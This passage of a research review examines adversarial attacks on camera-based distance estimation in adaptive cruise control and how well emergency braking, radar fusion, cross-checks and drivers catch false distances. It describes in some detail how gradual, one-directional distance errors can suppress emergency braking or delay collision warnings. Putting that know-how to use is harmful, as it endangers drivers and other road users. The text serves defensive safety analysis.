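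Wu and colleagues did not test AdROD on distance, and its merging rule could preserve a distance error. If a box from the original detector and one from the generated detectors have the same class and an IoU of at least 0.6, AdROD keeps the original detector's box, which is normally more precise. If an attack shrank that box evenly to an IoU of 0.6 with the correct one, AdROD would discard the correct box, and the width formula would give a distance of almost 52 metres for a car 40 metres away. If the IoU were lower, AdROD would keep both boxes, and a system that follows the nearest detected vehicle would use the correct distance.

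Another gap in the faster version is that it runs the extra detectors only when a box disappears, so a box that shrinks but stays on the car would not trigger them.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

*PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on images that combine patches with small changes across the image, so that they also resist kinds of attack not used in training, such as textures that cover a large part of an object. The researchers report better robustness than earlier methods, even when the attacker adapts to the defence, but they did not test distance estimation either.

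*ARMOR* (2026) trains a YOLOv3 detector to find cars in aerial images. When the attacker knew the defence and designed the attack around it, the detector still found cars with an average confidence of 0.62 in the published examples, while confidence with the other defences fell below the usual threshold of 0.50. The test used 63 images from one video of a side street, and a car seen from above looks very different from the rear of a lead vehicle.

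A stronger kind of defence is backed by a proof rather than a test result. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that makes copies of an image, each with a different part masked, so that any patch up to a given size is hidden in at least one copy. It then compares the labels and confidence scores that a classifier gives these copies. For images that meet certain conditions, the defence provably warns of every patch that causes a wrong label.

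The proof covers only the label of a whole image, so it does not rule out a patch that leaves the label "car" unchanged but adds 15 metres to the distance. Masking is also harder to use for distance estimation, because a mask over part of a car can change the size of the box. A comparable guarantee for ACC would have to limit the error in metres.

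## Can radar, emergency braking or the driver catch a false distance?

A safeguard can catch a false distance only if it gets the true distance from another source. If automatic emergency braking uses the same corrupted image as adaptive cruise control, both systems get the same false distance. Whether a second sensor is independent also depends on the attack. If malware alters the images from one camera, a second camera may still show the real scene, but an adversarial patch on the back of a truck appears in the images from both.

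Zhou and colleagues looked up the AEB sensors of ten car models that openpilot supports. Seven combine a camera with radar. The descriptions of the other three are vaguer, such as "camera and/or radar". Some cars lose their built-in AEB when the owner installs openpilot.

### When emergency braking acts

The AEB in Zhou and colleagues' simulations compares the time to collision with four thresholds, which depend on the ego speed V in metres per second:

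- **Warning:** 2.5 + V/4.5 seconds
- **90% braking:** V/2.8 seconds
- **95% braking:** V/5.8 seconds
- **Full braking:** V/9.8 seconds

V/9.8 is the time needed to stop from speed V when braking at 9.8 metres per second squared, about the hardest braking possible on a dry road. The warning threshold is based on a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, followed by braking at 4.5 metres per second squared.

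Chen, Xiao and colleagues use V/3.8 for the first braking phase in their study of openpilot 0.9.7. This value is more plausible than V/2.8, because with V/2.8 a car travelling faster than about 18.5 metres per second (67 km/h) would brake before it warned the driver.

The table uses V/3.8 and shows a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second.

| Action | Time to collision | Gap with a correct distance | Gap if the estimate is 15 m too long |
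|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5.8 s | 88 m | 73 m |
| 90% braking | 3.9 s | 59 m | 44 m |
| 95% braking | 2.6 s | 39 m | 24 m |
| Full braking | 1.5 s | 23 m | 8 m |

The constant error delays every action by one second. The car would still stop in time, because it starts to brake at 44 metres and needs only about 19 metres when decelerating at 6 metres per second squared.

A distance error does more harm if it grows as fast as the gap shrinks, because the measured gap then stays constant, the estimated time to collision is infinite, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not activate. Zhou and colleagues' attack makes the gap seem to shrink more slowly than it does, so it can disable an AEB system that shares its camera with adaptive cruise control.

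### AEB with its own camera

Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulated attacks with a model of the driver and with openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking commands. They then varied the automatic emergency braking (AEB).

| AEB setting | Share of collisions prevented |
|---|---|
| Own camera with unaltered images | 51.3% |
| Same altered images as ACC | 17.4% |
| Switched off | 17.4% |

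Against the optimised attack, automatic emergency braking (AEB) that used the altered images added nothing to the protection from the driver and the command limits. Without AEB, those two safeguards prevented all 534 collisions that Auto-PGD had caused and all 7 from random values. Auto-PGD's changes were visible enough that the simulated driver intervened in every run.

Another experiment shows the effect of the corrupted input more directly. The researchers replayed the driving commands that openpilot had issued under attack, but with unaltered images. AEB now had a correct distance, and the safeguards prevented 65.5% of the collisions. In a test with a different set of false driving commands, switching AEB on raised the share of collisions prevented from 18.1% to 79.7%.

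Surprisingly, almost half of the attacks still succeeded when AEB had its own camera. AEB intervened in every run, but according to Zhou and colleagues, the gradual change in the car's motion delayed it too long. The published thresholds don't explain why it intervened too late. If the lead vehicle holds its speed and the ego vehicle, travelling at V metres per second, is closing at c metres per second, the gap at the first braking threshold is cV/3.8 metres. Braking at a metres per second squared uses up c²/(2a) metres of that gap. Since c can't exceed V, a deceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared is always enough to avoid a collision.

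The simulated AEB probably braked later than the formulas imply. In two of the four scenarios, the ego vehicle started at 60 mph, 75 metres behind a vehicle at 35 mph, so it was 6.7 seconds from a collision. Under the formulas, the first braking threshold at that speed is 7.1 seconds, so AEB would have braked at once, even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues calibrated the safety features to avoid false alarms, which may have changed the thresholds. They also tested the AEB on its own and had no collisions in 500 runs, but only at speeds up to 58 km/h.

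### How realistic is the simulated driver?

In the test with the real Lexus, the warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact. Zhou and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, so every warning would have come too late. But if the Lexus was travelling at its set speed of 28 mph and the mock car at 5 mph, a driver who reacted in 1.2 seconds and braked at 6 metres per second squared would have avoided the collision after a 2.2-second warning, though not after a 1.5-second one.

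The simulated driver responds to collision warnings, unexpected acceleration, hard braking, a speed more than 10% above the set speed, a gap of less than about one car length, or an obvious change to the image on openpilot's display. The driver notices each of these within 10 milliseconds and acts 2.5 seconds later, but never steers.

The driver model is too optimistic because real drivers can be distracted, but they can also see the gap shrinking long before it is down to one car length. If the driver in the model notices the gap when it is 5 metres, a closing speed of 2 metres per second is enough to cause a collision before the driver brakes.

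The attack's success also depends on how easily the driver notices changes on the display. By default, the driver model reacted when the average perturbation exceeded 15%. Lowering this threshold to 1% reduced the attack's success rate from 82.6% to 20.4%, and lowering it to 0.5% reduced the rate to zero. Thresholds above 1.5% did not change the success rate.

Zhou and colleagues also asked 30 people to watch recorded drives on the display of a parked car. None would have taken over in the videos with the two least visible versions of the attack. When shown a picture of the physical patch from Guo and colleagues' truck attack, 80% said they would take over. The study tested whether people notice a change on a screen, not whether they would notice their car getting too close to another one.

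### Which safeguards worked together?

Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested more combinations by adding errors directly to openpilot's distance estimate. In some runs, they also corrupted its steering. The table shows the share of accidents each combination prevented.

| Safeguards | Distance error | Distance and steering errors |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 38.3% |
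| AEB with the false distance | 19.2% | 25.8% |
| AEB with an independent distance | 100% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits, AEB with the false distance | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits, AEB with an independent distance | 100% | 51.7% |

When only the distance was wrong, automatic emergency braking (AEB) with an independent distance measurement prevented every accident. AEB that used the false distance braked in only 19.2% of runs and prevented the same share of accidents, so it seems to have worked whenever it braked.

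Shorter reaction times helped only to a point. With reaction times of 1 to 2 seconds, the driver alone prevented 53 to 55% of the accidents, compared with 40 to 43% at 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the simulated driver braked in only 66% of runs. In many of the other runs, the simulated driver apparently never detected the danger, so reacting faster would not have helped.

When the steering was also corrupted, the driver did better alone than with all the other safeguards. The command limits seem to be the cause. With the driver and the command limits but no AEB, the share was only 38.3%, and adding AEB raised it to about 50%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the result to AEB, which has priority and overrides the driver. The paper doesn't explain why the share dropped when the researchers added the command limits.

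The researchers also tested a neural network that received correct sensor data and took over the pedals and steering when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. Rear-end collisions fell to 1.7% of runs with a distance error, but even with correct data, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs.

### Averaging camera and radar keeps part of the error

Many cars combine camera and radar with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the sensor that it expects to be less noisy. For one distance measured by both sensors at the same moment, the combined value is

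Z = (σ_r² · z_c + σ_c² · z_r) / (σ_c² + σ_r²)

Here z_c and z_r are the camera and radar distances, and σ_c and σ_r are their expected random errors. The full filter also uses a prediction from earlier measurements, but a constant camera error eventually shifts the filter's distance estimate by the same fraction of that error as in this formula.

Suppose an attack adds 15 metres to the camera's distance and the radar is correct.

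| Expected camera error | Expected radar error | Weight of the camera | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 20% | 3 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 50% | 7.5 m |
| 1 m | 2 m | 80% | 12 m |

The standard filter's weights for the camera and radar don't depend on what the sensors measure, so if the camera's distance suddenly differs from the radar's by 15 metres, the camera keeps its usual weight. The filter is designed for random errors that average out to zero, but an attack that shifts the distance in one direction causes errors that don't.

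Zhou and colleagues added a simulated radar to openpilot. The radar reduced the distance error under attack but did not prevent the collisions. They note that some production systems give the camera more weight than the radar.

### A late warning despite a working radar

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, calculated how an attacker could delay a collision warning without touching the radar. Their simulated system found vehicles with YOLOv2, took their distance from a depth camera and combined the result with radar in a Kalman filter. It warned the driver when the gap fell to

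d = 1.2c + c²/(0.8g)

where c is the closing speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance lost while the driver reacts for 1.2 seconds, and the second is the distance needed to brake at 0.4g.

In the main example, the ego vehicle travelled at 27 metres per second and the lead vehicle at 17. Without an attack, the driver would start braking at a gap of 14.57 metres and need 12.76, so the cars would not collide. The attack delayed the warning by half a second, so the driver would start braking at 9.58 metres, too late to avoid a collision.

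The attack worked mainly through the camera's speed measurement. To suppress the warning for the full half-second, the attacker needed to be able to change the measurements by up to 18 metres or 18 metres per second. The camera could then show the lead vehicle pulling away at 8 metres per second while the radar showed it approaching at 10 metres per second. The filter averaged the two speeds, although the contradiction between them is easy to detect.

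Ma and colleagues also produced false warnings. If the driver braked for two seconds in response, a distracted driver 7 metres behind would hit the braking car. This case is extreme, because a 7-metre gap at 27 metres per second is a headway of only 0.26 seconds.

Ma and colleagues showed that averaging the camera's measurements with those of a correct radar doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Their attacker knew the filter's parameters and altered the camera's measurements rather than its images, so the results don't show that a patch on a car could produce the necessary errors.

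### Rejecting a distance that doesn't fit

A system can compare the camera and radar distances before combining them. With expected random errors of 2 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar, the two distances should normally differ by no more than about 6.7 metres, or three standard deviations. If the software discards camera distances beyond that limit, a 15-metre error has no effect. An attacker who stays just below the limit can still shift the combined distance by 1.3 metres, compared with 3 metres under plain averaging.

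Comparing the camera and radar distances doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Using the shorter distance protects against errors that make the lead vehicle seem too far away, but then a false radar echo can make the car brake. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers attacks that could corrupt radar data by changing distances, adding false targets or removing real ones.

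The software in *RACF* (2026) compares three distances, one from a depth camera, one from lidar and one predicted from the car's motion. When they disagree, it selects a cautious value instead of blending all three.

A motion check easily catches sudden jumps in distance, but not a gradual error. At 20 frames per second, an error that grows by 5 metres per second adds only 0.25 metres per frame, well within normal noise. Over a longer period, the growing error looks like the lead vehicle has sped up.

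If the network outputs distance separately, the size of the bounding box can be used to check it. For example, suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car's box is 60 pixels wide and the network puts the car at 45 metres. The car would then have to be 2.7 metres wide, which is too wide for a car. But if the software calculates distance from the box, the check always passes because both numbers come from the same measurement.

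*AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to detect attacks from inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive images. This could reveal changes to a single camera's data. A printed patch is harder to catch this way because it is a physical object that looks much the same to every camera.

Detection also has to be fast enough. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proves that a car can still stop if the system detects an attack within h seconds and the gap at the start was at least

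d_safe = hv + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed and a its braking deceleration. The car covers at most hv before detection, so the braking distance v²/(2a) remains. The proof assumes that the car doesn't speed up in the meantime, but speeding up is exactly what a false distance can cause. The required gap is also large. At 25 metres per second, with one second for detection and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it is 77 metres, about twice the gap at a headway of 1.5 seconds.

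### The cost of false braking

A strict cross-check also reacts to ordinary noise. If random errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations rejects about 0.27% of correct measurements, or roughly three per minute at 20 frames per second. Emergency braking after every rejection would be intolerable, so a system has to wait for several suspicious frames or respond more gently.

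Ganiuly and colleagues tested both approaches in their lidar simulations. Requiring AEB to detect an obstacle in three consecutive frames before braking reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%, but would delay genuine braking by a tenth of a second at 20 frames per second. Another rule slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. When a lead vehicle disappeared, this rule cut collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of highway runs, but trips took 6.8% longer.

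False braking also happens without an attack. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. It received 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. Truck drivers have also reported false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass.

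A standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 will require better automatic emergency braking in the US, but the date is uncertain. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new cars and light trucks will have to avoid hitting a lead vehicle at up to 62 mph and brake for imminent collisions at up to 90 mph. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light.

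The proposal would also add procedures to verify that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Malfunction detection may not catch an adversarial patch, because the camera still works normally.
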